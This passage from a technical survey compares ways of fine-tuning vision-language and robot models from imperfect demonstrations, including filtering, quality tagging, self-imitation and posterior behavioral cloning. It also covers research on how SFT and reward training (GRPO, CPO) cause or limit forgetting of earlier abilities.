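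The critic learns from the recorded rewards, using the same one-turn estimate as in the card-game example. An untrained critic filters almost at random, so in the card games the researchers first set m to minus infinity, so that the model copied everything, then raised it to 0 after a few hundred updates. Each game's dataset had 28,800 turns, 24,000 of them random legal moves. On NumberLine and blackjack, the models matched or beat the reference scores from RL4VLM.

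A harder test used 27 web tasks that involve clicking. Four models produced about 364,000 recorded turns, and half the time the program forced the reply to begin with a randomly chosen command. Grigsby and colleagues then trained MoonDream2, the weakest of the four, on these recordings. The table shows results averaged over the 27 tasks.

| Model | Tasks completed | Valid commands |
|---|---|---|
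| MoonDream2, untrained | 0% | 44% |
| MoonDream2 with SFT | 13% | 19% |
| MoonDream2 with AFSFT | 31% | 92% |
| xLAM, the best model in the data | 39% | 100% |

Plain SFT made valid commands rarer than before training, because the model also copied the invalid ones. The filter corrected this, with help from a reward that subtracted 2 points for every invalid command. The filter was less reliable at picking the right command among valid ones. On a task that required selecting an option, xLAM succeeded 67% of the time, while the AFSFT model never succeeded, even though it wrote valid commands 96% of the time.

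The filter helps least when the demonstrations are good. If every demonstrated token is about as good as what the model would write, all the advantages are close to zero, and small errors in the critic determine which tokens the model copies. Grigsby and colleagues suggest going back to ordinary SFT in that case.

### When the critic shares the data's bias

The critic learns from the same recordings that it filters, so some of their biases remain after filtering. A filter can only remove examples, so if no demonstrator ever played the best move, it keeps the best moves that were recorded. If the recorded reward is a poor proxy, the critic learns to predict the proxy, and the filter selects the demonstrations that exploit it.

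The filter can also drop good actions when demonstrators' habits are correlated with their skill. Suppose an expert always opens a Points24 hand with "(" and usually wins, while a novice always opens the same hand with "2" and usually loses, although both openings are equally good. The critic predicts high returns after "(" and low returns after "2", so the filter drops "2". AFSFT's critic estimates how well the current model would play from each position, not how well the demonstrator did. This helps only a little, because the model learned how to play after "2" from the novice and also plays badly there.

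New play can correct this, because the model may open with "2" and then continue well. AFSFT uses the same update on recorded and new data, so developers can let the model start collecting its own games partway through training. They still need the filter when they do this. Grigsby and colleagues also tried training the model directly towards whichever tokens the critic valued most, but this failed. MoonDream2 has a vocabulary of 51,200 tokens, most of which never appear in the data, so the critic's values for them are close to random.

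### Keeping every example but marking its quality

Filtering out bad demonstrations discards data that may still teach a model something about how objects move or what a screen contains. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) introduces RECAP, a method that trains a robot model on all the recorded actions and adds an input marking each one as having a high or low advantage. When the robot is working, its prompt specifies high advantage.

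RECAP's critic first learns from human demonstrations how long a task usually takes to finish from each situation. It then rates each action against what the demonstrators normally achieved, so a bad habit they all shared looks average. Later rounds add the robot's own attempts and human corrections, which can expose such a habit. Amin and colleagues report more than twice the throughput and about half as many failures on some of the hardest tasks, but those gains come from the new data as well as the critic's ratings.

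In *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared these options using 5,000 human demonstrations with natural hesitations and detours. They trained three robot models in each of several ways: copying everything equally, giving better moments more weight, keeping only the better half, or adding a quality tag from 1 to 5 to the instruction. They then gave each model the same fine-tuning on 24 new tasks.

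No method was best for all three models. In the main runs, tagging whole episodes improved on plain cloning for each model, from 57.4% to 58.0%, from 5.1% to 8.8% and from 25.8% to 27.8%. But across three training runs per model, tagging beat cloning in only six of nine comparisons and tied in one. For the third model, filtering beat tagging in every matched comparison.

Some of this inconsistency comes from the quality score, which measures how often the robot made progress over the next ten frames. The score agreed only moderately with human judgments (correlations of 0.53 and 0.61 for two versions). When the researchers used one version to choose short stretches of action, the third model did 3 points worse than it did with a random half of the data.

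Yan, Gong and colleagues warn that such scores may undervalue preparation and recovery. A robot that goes back for a cup it has dropped makes little immediate progress. If a filter removes those moments, the remaining demonstrations look cleaner but no longer show the robot how to recover, which is what a cloned model most needs after a mistake.

### Copying the model's own successes

In DAgger, a teacher fills gaps in the demonstrations by specifying what to do in situations the learner reached. In their Octo-small study, Wang and colleagues instead add the robot's own successful attempts to the demonstrations, without a teacher, as long as those attempts are short enough.

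The resulting 93% average success rate also beat SFT on 100 demonstrations per task, which reached 89%. That lead comes from one task, reaching for a target, where SFT reached 32% and the joint method 93%. On the other nine tasks, SFT with 100 demonstrations averaged 95% and the joint method 93%. So ten demonstrations plus practice worked almost as well as a hundred demonstrations, which is still a useful reduction in the data needed.

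The weight on the PPO loss rises along a fixed curve, tanh(t/40,000) at step t, regardless of how well the robot performs, although Wang and colleagues describe the balance between the PPO and imitation losses as adapting during training. The weight on imitation never falls, so the method depends on the stored episodes being good.

A robot that copies its own successes doesn't entrench a risky shortcut through luck alone. Suppose a risky route takes 40 steps and works 30% of the time, while a safe route takes 60 steps and works 90% of the time. If the robot tries each route 50 times, it stores 15 risky successes and 45 safe ones. Only a quarter of the stored episodes use the risky route, so copying them makes that route rarer, and the next round makes it rarer still.

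The length limit can reverse this. If the limit were 50 steps, only the risky successes would be short enough for the robot to copy. Using the longest expert episode as the limit makes this less likely, but it still excludes any method slower than all ten demonstrations, even if it is more reliable.

False successes are more dangerous because PPO and the imitation loss both reinforce them. If the simulator counts a drawer as closed when the robot has only jammed it, every jammed drawer can become a demonstration. Correcting the reward would fix PPO's next batch, but the imitation loss would keep reinforcing the jamming until someone deleted the old episodes.

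### Removing the examples a model always fails

In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) sort training examples by difficulty. The model answers each question eight times. An example is easy if all eight answers are right, hard if all eight are wrong, and medium otherwise. A model trained with GRPO learns almost nothing from the easy and hard groups, while one trained with ordinary SFT learns from all three. Lu and colleagues argue that this difference explains much of reward training's advantage on unfamiliar tests.

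They first trained separate models on equal amounts of easy, medium and hard data. The task was to name the object in a photograph, and one test of unfamiliar images used drawings and other artistic versions of the objects. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 57.3% on that test before training, 58.7% after training on medium examples and 43.3% after training on hard ones, although both groups helped about equally on ordinary photographs.

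The main experiment used this task and a second one, which was to draw a box around a described object. The last column averages the results of two unfamiliar tests for each task.

| Training of the 7B model | Ordinary photographs | Unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.3% | 59.1% |
| SFT on all examples | 93.7% | 57.6% |
| GRPO | 90.8% | 59.5% |
| SFT on medium examples | 92.2% | 60.4% |
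| SFT on easy and medium examples | 91.4% | 62.1% |

Hard examples made up only 13.5% of the photographs. Even a 5% share of hard examples lowered performance on the artistic images by 3.7 points. Lu and colleagues found that these examples produce larger gradients, so a few of them can dominate an update.

Selection doesn't explain everything that GRPO does. On the box-drawing task, GRPO gave the 3B model its best scores on both unfamiliar tests. When the researchers trained all of that model's weights instead of a LoRA correction, GRPO scored 50.6% on the artistic images, compared with 45.0% for SFT on medium examples.

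Some hard examples have wrong labels, so a good model "fails" them by answering correctly, but others require skills the model hasn't learned yet. A model that gets a question right 10% of the time still fails all eight attempts 43% of the time. Sorting by difficulty also misses bias that the model shares. If the model gives the same wrong answer as the label, the example counts as easy and stays in.

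S-GRPO, the captioning method described earlier, has the model copy a reference answer when every attempt has failed, rather than deleting the example. The two approaches suit different kinds of failure. The captioning model could write captions but not in the style of the references, and a little copying taught it that style. In the photograph task, the model already named most objects correctly, so the remaining failures probably included many ambiguous or atypical pictures. Before deleting hard examples, a developer needs to know whether the model lacks a skill or the example is poor.

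Removing hard examples also helped with written reasoning. A large model, GLM-4.5, wrote solutions to school science and mathematics questions, and Lu and colleagues kept only those with correct answers. SFT on all of these gave the 7B model an average of 53.9% on six tests, and SFT on only those of medium difficulty gave 55.3%. Training the 7B model on its own correct answers gave 53.2%, lower than either result with GLM-4.5's solutions.

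### Cleaning the data for a planner

In *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested data cleaning on a larger scale. They used Craftax-Classic, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights, with 22 achievements to unlock. Planning programs written by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.7 set goals for a game-playing agent, and recordings of its play yielded about 8.9 million observations.

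To build their dataset, CCGP-2M, the researchers removed malformed and duplicate records and scored the rest. Records scored higher when the goal changed, an achievement was near or the player's survival was at risk. Rare goals also raised the score, by a factor of up to four, and recently repeated goals lowered it. A quota for each episode kept long games from dominating the dataset. The comparison dataset was two million samples drawn at random from the same recordings.

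A VLM trained on the cleaned data led to higher game scores and rewards than one trained on the random sample with each of three training methods, including plain SFT. Both datasets held two million samples, so size can't explain the difference. But the cleaning changed several things at once, and the study doesn't show which one mattered.

The VLM in this study only suggests goals, and PPO trains a separate small network that takes those goals as input and chooses the moves in the game. Because the VLM's weights stay fixed throughout PPO, the result can't show whether cleaner demonstrations protect a VLM from damage during its own reward training. The small network can also learn to ignore bad goals, because its reward comes from the game. It scored 26.7% with goals from an untrained VLM, compared with 24.8% for PPO with no goals.

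The finding about the supervised stage does carry over. A VLM can learn more from the same number of examples when fewer of them are repetitive or malformed. However, the cleaning score is higher for rare and eventful moments and doesn't measure whether the recorded goal was wise. This matters for biased data because if the planning programs made the same mistake consistently, Qi and colleagues' method would keep it.

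### Imitation that leaves room for reward training

The remaining approach is to keep the demonstrations and change how the model learns from them. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that cloning can make a useful action too rare for reward training to find. This can happen even with a good demonstrator. If the demonstrator takes an action 20% of the time in some situation, there is a 51% chance that none of three recordings of that situation will include it. In that case, a model that clones the recordings perfectly never tries the action.

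Their remedy treats the demonstrations as limited evidence about what the demonstrator might do. Suppose there are A possible actions, and the data contain situation s a total of n(s) times, with action a chosen n(s, a) of those times. Plain cloning gives the action a probability of n(s, a)/n(s). If every way of behaving was equally plausible beforehand, the average over all the behaviours that remain plausible is

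$$\pi_{\text{post}}(a|s) = \frac{n(s,a)+1}{n(s)+A}$$

With ten possible actions, an action that appears in none of three recordings gets a probability of 1/13, or 7.7%, while one that appears in none of 990 recordings gets 0.1%. The model therefore follows the demonstrator closely when there are many recordings and is more likely to try other actions when there are few. The full method mixes a small share of this policy with plain cloning.

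Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere would also keep actions available, but it would spoil well-practised moves. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that their mixture keeps plain cloning's guarantee on initial performance, up to a constant factor. They also prove that it makes the demonstrator's actions much easier to find than uniform randomness can at the same level of performance.

Counting doesn't work for robot actions because they are continuous. The researchers instead train many small networks, each on a different random resample of the demonstrations, and measure how much their predictions disagree in each situation. They then add random noise to the demonstrated actions, with more noise where the networks disagree more, and train a policy to imitate the noisy actions.

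An experiment on 16 simulated kitchen tasks tested how much each cloned policy could improve. The robot made 2,000 practice attempts per task, and a critic model learned from them which actions worked. The robot then sampled several actions at each step and took the one the critic rated highest.

| Cloning method | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 22.2% | 36.3% |
| Same noise everywhere | 20.9% | 47.6% |
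| Noise where data are thin | 23.5% | 63.4% |

The method also helped when reward training changed the policy's weights. With a PPO-style algorithm, the robot needed about half as many samples to reach 75% success on the hardest of three single-task tests. On a real robot arm, the policies first learned from ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot. Practice then raised the plain policy from 3 to 5 successes in 20 attempts, and the new policy from 7 to 13.

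A further test, on a lifting task, suggests why it works. Wagenmaker and colleagues used one policy to gather the practice data and another to supply the actions to choose from afterwards. Plain cloning in both roles reached 68%. Using the new policy only to supply the actions reached 83%, while using it only to gather the data reached 29%. The gain therefore came from having better actions to choose from, not from more exploration during practice. This finding applies to choosing among samples, and the researchers could not separate the two roles in the PPO-style training.

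Too much noise lowers performance before and after reward training. The method protects against gaps that come from having few examples, but it can't correct a consistent bias. If a demonstrator avoids a useful action in 990 recordings, more recordings from that demonstrator only lower the probability that the model gives the action. The proof covers only actions that the demonstrator would sometimes take.

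Wagenmaker and colleagues leave language models to future work, and the counting formula would need to change before it could be applied to them. MoonDream2 has a vocabulary of 51,200 tokens, so with three examples of a situation, the formula would give more than 99.9% of the probability to tokens that the demonstrator never used there, nearly all of them nonsense. A version for VLMs would have to spread probability over sensible alternatives only. Wang, Gu and colleagues did something similar for text-only models by training on a softened copy of the model's own predictions.

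## Which abilities outside the training task are lost

Cleaner demonstrations and better rewards can improve a model at its training task, but they do not directly protect abilities it already had, such as counting objects in a photograph or reading a scanned letter. These abilities depend on the same weights as the training task, so an update that improves one answer also changes many others.

### How a card game can change answers about photographs

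A plain policy-gradient step changes the weights by ηÂ∇log π(a|s). Here η is the learning rate, and the gradient ∇log π(a|s) lists how strongly each weight affects the log-probability of output a. The same step changes the log-probability of an answer a′ in an unrelated situation s′ by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(a'|s') \approx \eta\hat{A}\;\nabla\log\pi(a|s)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(a'|s')$$

The dot product is zero if the two outputs depend on different weights. If they share weights, rewarding the first output can make the second more likely or less likely.

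Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, both starting at 0. It plays the right card with probability σ(u + v) and answers a question about a photograph correctly with probability σ(2 − u), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

| Weights | Right card | Right answer about the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Before training: u = 0, v = 0 | 50% | 88% |
| u = 4, v = 0 | 98% | 12% |
| u = 2, v = 2 | 98% | 50% |
| u = 0, v = 4 | 98% | 88% |

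All three trained versions earn the same reward in the card game, so the reward does not favour the last one. Ordinary gradient steps raise u and v equally and end at u = v = 2, where the model loses 38 points on photographs.

Larger models also have many solutions that earn the same reward. Lou, Guo and colleagues taught Qwen2-VL-2B to recognise 200 classes of image in ten successive tasks (*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, 2026). The model forgot less when trained with GRPO than with SFT, but it still forgot a noticeable amount. Some answers that earned full reward were much further than others from what the model would have written before the current task.

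A further experiment changed which correct answers earned a reward. When every answer in a group was correct, one version of GRPO rewarded only those close to the earlier model, and forgetting decreased. Another version rewarded only those far from it, and forgetting increased. Because the experiment directly changed the drift from the earlier model, it is stronger evidence that drift causes forgetting than a correlation would be.

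### Forgetting, changed formats and failed transfer

Forgetting means losing an ability that the model had before training. If a robot is trained at one table and then fails at another, it may never have been able to work at the second table, which would be a failure to generalise. Researchers need a score from before training to distinguish forgetting from failure to generalise.

A model's score can fall because it has changed how it answers, even if it still has the ability being tested. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained the text-only model Llama-3.1-8B on Countdown, an arithmetic game. After SFT, its win rate on a test of general conversation fell from 41.6% to 0%, while reward training left it at 42.0%. The fall to zero suggests that the model had begun to answer every request as if it were the game, rather than that it had lost everything it knew. They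 also cite earlier work in which a suitable prompt or a little retraining restored abilities that had seemed lost.

Testing a model with more than one kind of prompt can help show whether a lower score comes from a lost ability or from faulty reasoning. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, ran each general test with and without an instruction to reason first. One of these tests, POPE, measures hallucination (reporting things that aren't there) by asking whether certain objects appear in a picture. After GRPO without a KL penalty, a VLM's POPE score fell from 86.6% to 74.2% when it reasoned first, but rose from 82.2% to 87.6% when it answered directly. The model could still recognise the objects, so the drop came from its written reasoning.

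### Evidence that reward training forgets little

In their main experiment, Lai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven visual question-answering tasks, one after another, covering subjects such as science, geometry and medical images. The table compares SFT with GRPO, which here included a small KL penalty. MMLU-Pro is a text test of knowledge and reasoning. The prompts for the three general tests asked for reasoning.

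| Measure | Before training | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final average on the seven tasks | 49.5% | 54.0% | 60.0% |
| Average change from each task's best score | n/a | −10.4 | −2.3 |
| MMMU | 52.1% | 40.1% | 54.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.5% | 30.6% | 48.3% |
| POPE | 86.6% | 81.4% | 88.5% |

Several details complicate the contrast between SFT and GRPO. SFT used a learning rate ten times GRPO's. GRPO also learned some tasks less well, reaching 41.3% on medical images against 62.2% for SFT. Some of SFT's losses weren't forgetting, since accuracy on geometry fell from 37.7% to 18.1% even when the researchers applied SFT to all seven tasks at once, including geometry. GRPO without written reasoning also scored only 23.8% on geometry, so answering without reasoning probably explains much of the loss.

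In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) dealt with the learning-rate problem by training dozens of models with different settings and comparing each method's best trade-offs between new and earlier abilities. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model, on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and the robot model OpenVLA on picking up a can. They tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. With GRPO, earlier abilities stayed almost level as performance on the new task rose. With SFT, improving on the new task meant losing earlier abilities, most sharply after training on mathematics.

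In VLMs, forgetting depends much more on the training settings with SFT than with GRPO. *On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL to classify small photographs, varying the learning rate and the length of training. GRPO caused little forgetting at any setting. High learning rates made SFT more accurate on the trained images but severely damaged other abilities. The study also took the vision encoders out of Qwen2-VL models trained on spatial reasoning and retrained them. The GRPO encoder then did about as well as the original, but the SFT encoder did worse. Changes in answer format can't explain that difference, so SFT had probably damaged how the model processes images.

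Learning less doesn't fully explain why GRPO forgets less. The next table shows results from Chen, Razin and colleagues for models trained on Countdown. The other tasks covered instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and safety. REINFORCE is a simple policy-gradient method, and SFT trained models to copy correct answers from a larger Llama model.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B: other tasks | Qwen2.5-7B: Countdown | Qwen2.5-7B: other tasks |
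|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +25.5 | −36.4 | +10.4 | −29.2 |
| REINFORCE | +7.5 | +0.8 | +11.9 | +0.1 |
| GRPO | +60.4 | +0.5 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

GRPO improved both models the most on the new task without lowering their average performance on other tasks. Lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting under SFT, but SFT then did not reach its usual accuracy on the new task, even with more training.

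### Why reward training might forget less

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reward training tends to find solutions close to the original model. Suppose a question has two correct answers, and a model gives the first 30% of the time, the second 10% and a wrong answer 60%. The closest model that is always right, measured by KL divergence from the original, gives the first answer 75% of the time and the second 25%. Its divergence is log(1/0.4), or 0.92. SFT on demonstrations that always give the second answer leads to a divergence of log(1/0.1), or 2.30.

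Policy-gradient training provably reaches the closest fully rewarded policy under idealised conditions, but real updates only approximate this. In the earlier example with two equally good opening moves, ordinary updates increased the preference for the more common one.

To test the idea, they trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how well it could still recognise clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so there were many perfect solutions. The KL divergence on the digits predicted the loss on clothing with an R² of 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect fit, while measures of how far the weights had moved reached at most 0.58. In the language models, the R² for KL divergence was 0.71. SFT forgot even less than reward training when it copied labels chosen to keep the KL divergence as low as possible, so protection against forgetting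 is not unique to reward training.

A second explanation is that on-policy data, meaning outputs the model produces itself during training, helps preserve earlier abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions. The two that used on-policy data kept more of the model's earlier abilities, whether or not they also penalised wrong answers. Chen, Razin and colleagues reached the same conclusion. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in their experiments, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. SFT also caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. Answers written once by the initial model didn't reduce forgetting as much.

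A third explanation, from Lai and colleagues, is that a model trained with GRPO, unlike one trained with SFT, learns almost nothing from questions it always or never answers correctly. Lu and colleagues gave a similar explanation for reward training's advantage on unfamiliar tests. Lai and colleagues' explanation overlaps with the on-policy one, because if a model's own answers are all correct, training on them leaves its probabilities unchanged on average.

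The KL explanation has weaker support outside the original experiments. Chen, Razin and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. One small Qwen model lost 14.0 points on general-knowledge questions with a divergence of 3.0, but 11.9 points with a divergence of 9.2.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found a contrary case in the text-only Qwen2.5-3B. The model kept more of its earlier abilities when trained with SFT and then with rewards than when trained with SFT alone, although its outputs moved further from the original model's. After both stages, it still used about 68% of the attention heads (small components that pass information between tokens) that it had originally used for science questions, compared with 52% after SFT alone. The study covers one model on one task.

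### Five newer tasks in sequence

The most direct challenge comes from Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They point out that the datasets used by Lai and colleagues were two to seven years older than the model, so the model may have already seen similar material, which would make the tasks easier to retain. They therefore built a benchmark, MRCL, from five datasets released between May and October 2025, choosing tasks on which the untrained model scored low and gave the correct answers low probabilities.

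The models learned, in order, to answer questions from medical textbooks, find routes, solve mathematics problems, solve visual puzzles and read financial charts. The researchers compared SFT, GRPO and GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips the probability ratio of a whole answer instead of each token. They also tested their own method, Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), which is GSPO with added protection against forgetting. The table shows how the route-finding score of Qwen3-VL-4B changed during training.

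| Most recent training | SFT | GRPO | GSPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 20.8% | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| Route finding | 72.8% | 46.1% | 85.9% | 83.6% |
| Mathematics | 52.8% | 11.0% | 59.6% | 72.2% |
| Puzzles | 14.9% | 11.0% | 39.9% | 70.6% |
| Financial charts | 5.7% | 15.3% | 43.2% | 73.7% |

After learning mathematics with GRPO, the model lost its gain in route finding and did worse at it than before any training. The scoring magnifies such losses because a route counts only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes about 90% of ten-step routes, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes about 60%.

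Reward training still caused less forgetting than SFT. Between the end of training on each task and the end of the sequence, accuracy fell by an average of 22.5 points across the five tasks with SFT, compared with 14.1 with GSPO, 10.9 with GRPO and 2.4 with CPO. The results therefore contradict the claim that reward training prevents forgetting.

Luo and colleagues also ran 11 tests from outside the sequence. The table shows six of them and the overall average for the 4B model.

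| Test | Before | SFT | GRPO | GSPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (college-level questions) | 51.2 | 24.8 | 39.7 | 35.5 | 50.0 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 56.9 | 51.3 | 65.1 | 62.8 | 73.9 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 68.2 | 51.2 | 47.6 | 59.9 | 49.4 |
| POPE (presence of objects) | 87.2 | 84.6 | 83.7 | 80.8 | 87.1 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 65.0 | 48.4 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 75.9 |
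| CountBenchQA (counting) | 82.9 | 66.8 | 70.1 | 68.0 | 85.3 |
| Average of all 11 | 59.5 | 44.9 | 53.1 | 50.9 | 64.3 |

GRPO and GSPO raised the MathVista score but lowered scores on counting, document reading and MathVision, another mathematics test. CPO raised the model's average score above the untrained model's, but its score on everyday scenes fell by nearly 19 points.

These comparisons are harder to interpret because the SFT models learned to answer directly, while the reward-trained models reasoned first. Scores before training also seem to depend heavily on the test set-up. For the untrained 8B model on MathVision, Luo and colleagues measured 36.8%, whereas the researchers who trained a model of the same size on *Super Mario Land* measured 54.6%. Some of the apparent gains over the untrained model may therefore come from better formatting rather than better reasoning.

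### A bound on the lost reward

The usual KL penalty compares the new and old models on inputs from the current task. In the two-weight example, all three trained versions have identical probabilities in the card game, so the penalty is the same for each, even though their accuracy on photographs ranges from 12% to 88%.

Luo and colleagues prove a bound that uses inputs from the old task instead. Let J_old be the average reward on that task, π̃ the model just after learning it, and π the model after later training. Then

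$$\left|J_{\text{old}}(\tilde\pi)-J_{\text{old}}(\pi)\right| \le B\sqrt{\frac{H\,D}{2}}$$

B is the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward, and H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer. D is the average KL divergence per token of the old model from the new one, KL(π̃‖π), measured on the old model's answers to questions from the old task.

The proof has three steps. First, the two models' average rewards differ by at most B times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of answers. Second, by Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between their distributions over whole answers. Third, that divergence is the sum of the divergences at each token, or H × D.

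With B = 1 and H = 200, a D of 0.0001 allows the average reward to fall by at most 0.1. A D of 0.01 raises that bound to 1, which allows any drop. For the 2,048-token answers allowed in training, keeping the bound at 0.1 would require a D of about 0.00001.

The bound limits how much a model can forget but doesn't predict how much it will. A model that rephrases its answers can have a large KL divergence and lose no reward, so the result from Rojas Nunez and colleagues doesn't contradict the bound. The bound also doesn't rule out current-task KL as a useful warning sign. Training that greatly changes a model's outputs on the new task often changes its outputs on old tasks too, but this isn't guaranteed.

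In the five-task experiment, adding a current-task KL penalty to GRPO raised the 4B model's final average from 48.5% to 52.2% but lowered the 2B model's from 44.3% to 42.3%. Both models learned new tasks less well with the penalty.

### How CPO works without old data

Measuring D directly requires questions from old tasks, which developers may no longer have. CPO replaces it with a penalty on the weights. For small changes from the old weights θ̃,

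$$D \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_k F_k\,(\theta_k-\tilde\theta_k)^2$$

F_k, the Fisher information of weight k, measures how sensitive the old model's outputs are to that weight. The formula has no term proportional to the change in a weight because D is at its minimum of zero when the weights haven't moved. It also ignores interactions between weights. Moving a weight by 0.01 adds 0.005 to D if F_k is 100, but only 0.00005 if F_k is 1.

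Calculating F_k would again require old data, so CPO estimates which weights matter from how far each one moved while the model was learning the old task. Policy-gradient updates are proportional to how sensitive the output is to each weight, so sensitive weights tend to move further. A weight's expected squared movement is provably proportional to F_k times another factor, so ranking weights by movement is reliable only if that factor doesn't vary too much between them.

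After each task, CPO adds the weights that moved most to a protected set S. In the 4B and 8B models, these are the top 2.5% in each weight matrix. During later tasks, training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S}|\theta_k-\tilde\theta_k|$$

where |S| is the number of protected weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. On the 4B model, CPO finished the sequence with an average of 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for GSPO. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave 56.2%, so the choice of weights mattered. Penalising squared movement gave 57.4%, because it let many protected weights move a little.

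During the first task, the protected set is empty, so CPO is identical to GSPO. In later tasks, CPO protects only weights that changed during earlier tasks of the sequence. This helps preserve an ability from the model's original training only if the ability depends on those weights, which may be why the 4B model still got worse at everyday scenes.

### What an average can hide

Many developers train a model on only one new task. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this case by training three sizes of Qwen3-VL separately on each of three MRCL tasks. Average scores on outside tests stayed about level, but some individual abilities declined sharply. The CountBenchQA score fell by as much as 67% of its original value, while scores in science, mathematics and reasoning rose in the same runs.

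To make such losses visible, the researchers calculate the relative change on every test and average only the k worst results. Applied to the 4B model that Luo and colleagues trained with CPO, this gives:

| Tests included | Average relative change |
|---|---|
| Worst one | −27.6% |
| Worst two | −14.9% |
| Worst three | −10.0% |
| All 11 | +10.9% |

A developer who saw only the last row would conclude that the model had improved in every area. The choice of tests also matters. The model trained on *Super Mario Land* kept its scores on three general tests, but none specifically tested counting or document reading. Kumar and colleagues argue that developers can't know in advance which ability a training run will damage, because the loss may have no obvious connection to the task.

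### Why the studies disagree

How much a model forgets during reward training probably depends partly on how familiar the new task is. Kumar and colleagues used nearly the same small experiment with digits and clothing as Shenfeld and colleagues but got a very different result. After GRPO on the digits, their network's accuracy on clothing fell from 88.7% to 16.7%. It had learned only the clothing before reward training, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues' network had learned some of the digit task together with the clothing.

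Chen, Razin and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation that represents old knowledge and a new task as two peaks of a probability curve. Reward training kept the old peak almost intact when the model started near the new one, but the model began to forget as its starting distance from the new peak grew. When the model started with a single peak, covering only the old knowledge, reward training caused slightly more forgetting than SFT.

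The training settings also differ. For reward training, Luo and colleagues used five times the learning rate of Lai and colleagues, and they left out the KL penalty in most runs. In the web-agent experiments described earlier, a higher learning rate alone made a harmless GRPO run destructive. No experiment has yet varied the age of the tasks while keeping these settings fixed, so familiarity is a plausible but unestablished explanation.

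### Hallucination and safety

Reward training has no consistent effect on hallucination. The table compares POPE scores, which are comparable only within each row.

| Study and model | Before | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.6 | 81.4 | 88.5 |
| Luo and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 81.9 | 82.0 |
| Luo and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-4B | 87.2 | 84.6 | 83.7 |
| Luo and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.7 | 83.3 | 84.5 |

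GRPO lowered the scores of two models and raised the scores of the other two. Its effect also depends on the prompt, since one model hallucinated more only when prompted to reason first. POPE tests only whether models can tell which objects are present, so it can't detect invented measurements or misread text.

There is less evidence on safety. Chen, Razin and colleagues included two sets of harmful or adversarial requests among their outside tasks, because fine-tuning often weakens a model's safety training. After GRPO, the average over all outside tasks fell by at most 3.4 points in their two larger models. However, those models process only text, and the average could hide a loss of safety.

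Neither Lai and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues included harmful requests in their general tests of VLMs. Yao and colleagues included them in their refusal experiments, but safety was the training task, so the results show the effects of a flawed safety reward rather than how training on an unrelated task affects safety. Lai and colleagues point out that a method that preserves a model's useful abilities can also preserve its biases and unsafe behaviour.

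## Methods that preserve abilities outside the training task

To preserve a model's other abilities, developers can penalise changes in its outputs, train on old material alongside the new task, limit how its weights change, or treat the model before or after the new training. These approaches need different data, and some slow new learning.

### Penalties for leaving the original model

A KL penalty requires a frozen copy of the model but no data from earlier training. In the robot study described earlier, the frozen copy had already learned to imitate demonstrations for the task. To protect general abilities, the copy should instead be made before any training on the new task.

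*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) is an early example of how a KL penalty can preserve abilities during reward training. Its model, which was not a language model, learned to play Minecraft from the screen with a mouse and keyboard by imitating about 70,000 hours of online video. The researchers fine-tuned it on videos of the early game, then rewarded it for collecting a sequence of items that ends in a diamond pickaxe. With a KL penalty for moving away from the original policy, the agent reached a reward of about 25 and made the pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes. Without the penalty, progress stalled after 100,000 of about 1.3 million episodes, and the agent obtained only the earliest items, such as logs and planks.

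The researchers think the agent probably lost skills it needed later, such as making a wooden pickaxe, while rewards were still teaching it to chop wood. Forgetting can therefore limit the score on the training task as well as damage other abilities.

As the two-weight example showed, a KL penalty computed only on the training task can miss damage to other abilities. Giving the penalty more weight doesn't solve this, because it still doesn't measure changes in how the model responds to photographs. The extra weight also slows learning by holding the model closer to its old way of playing cards.

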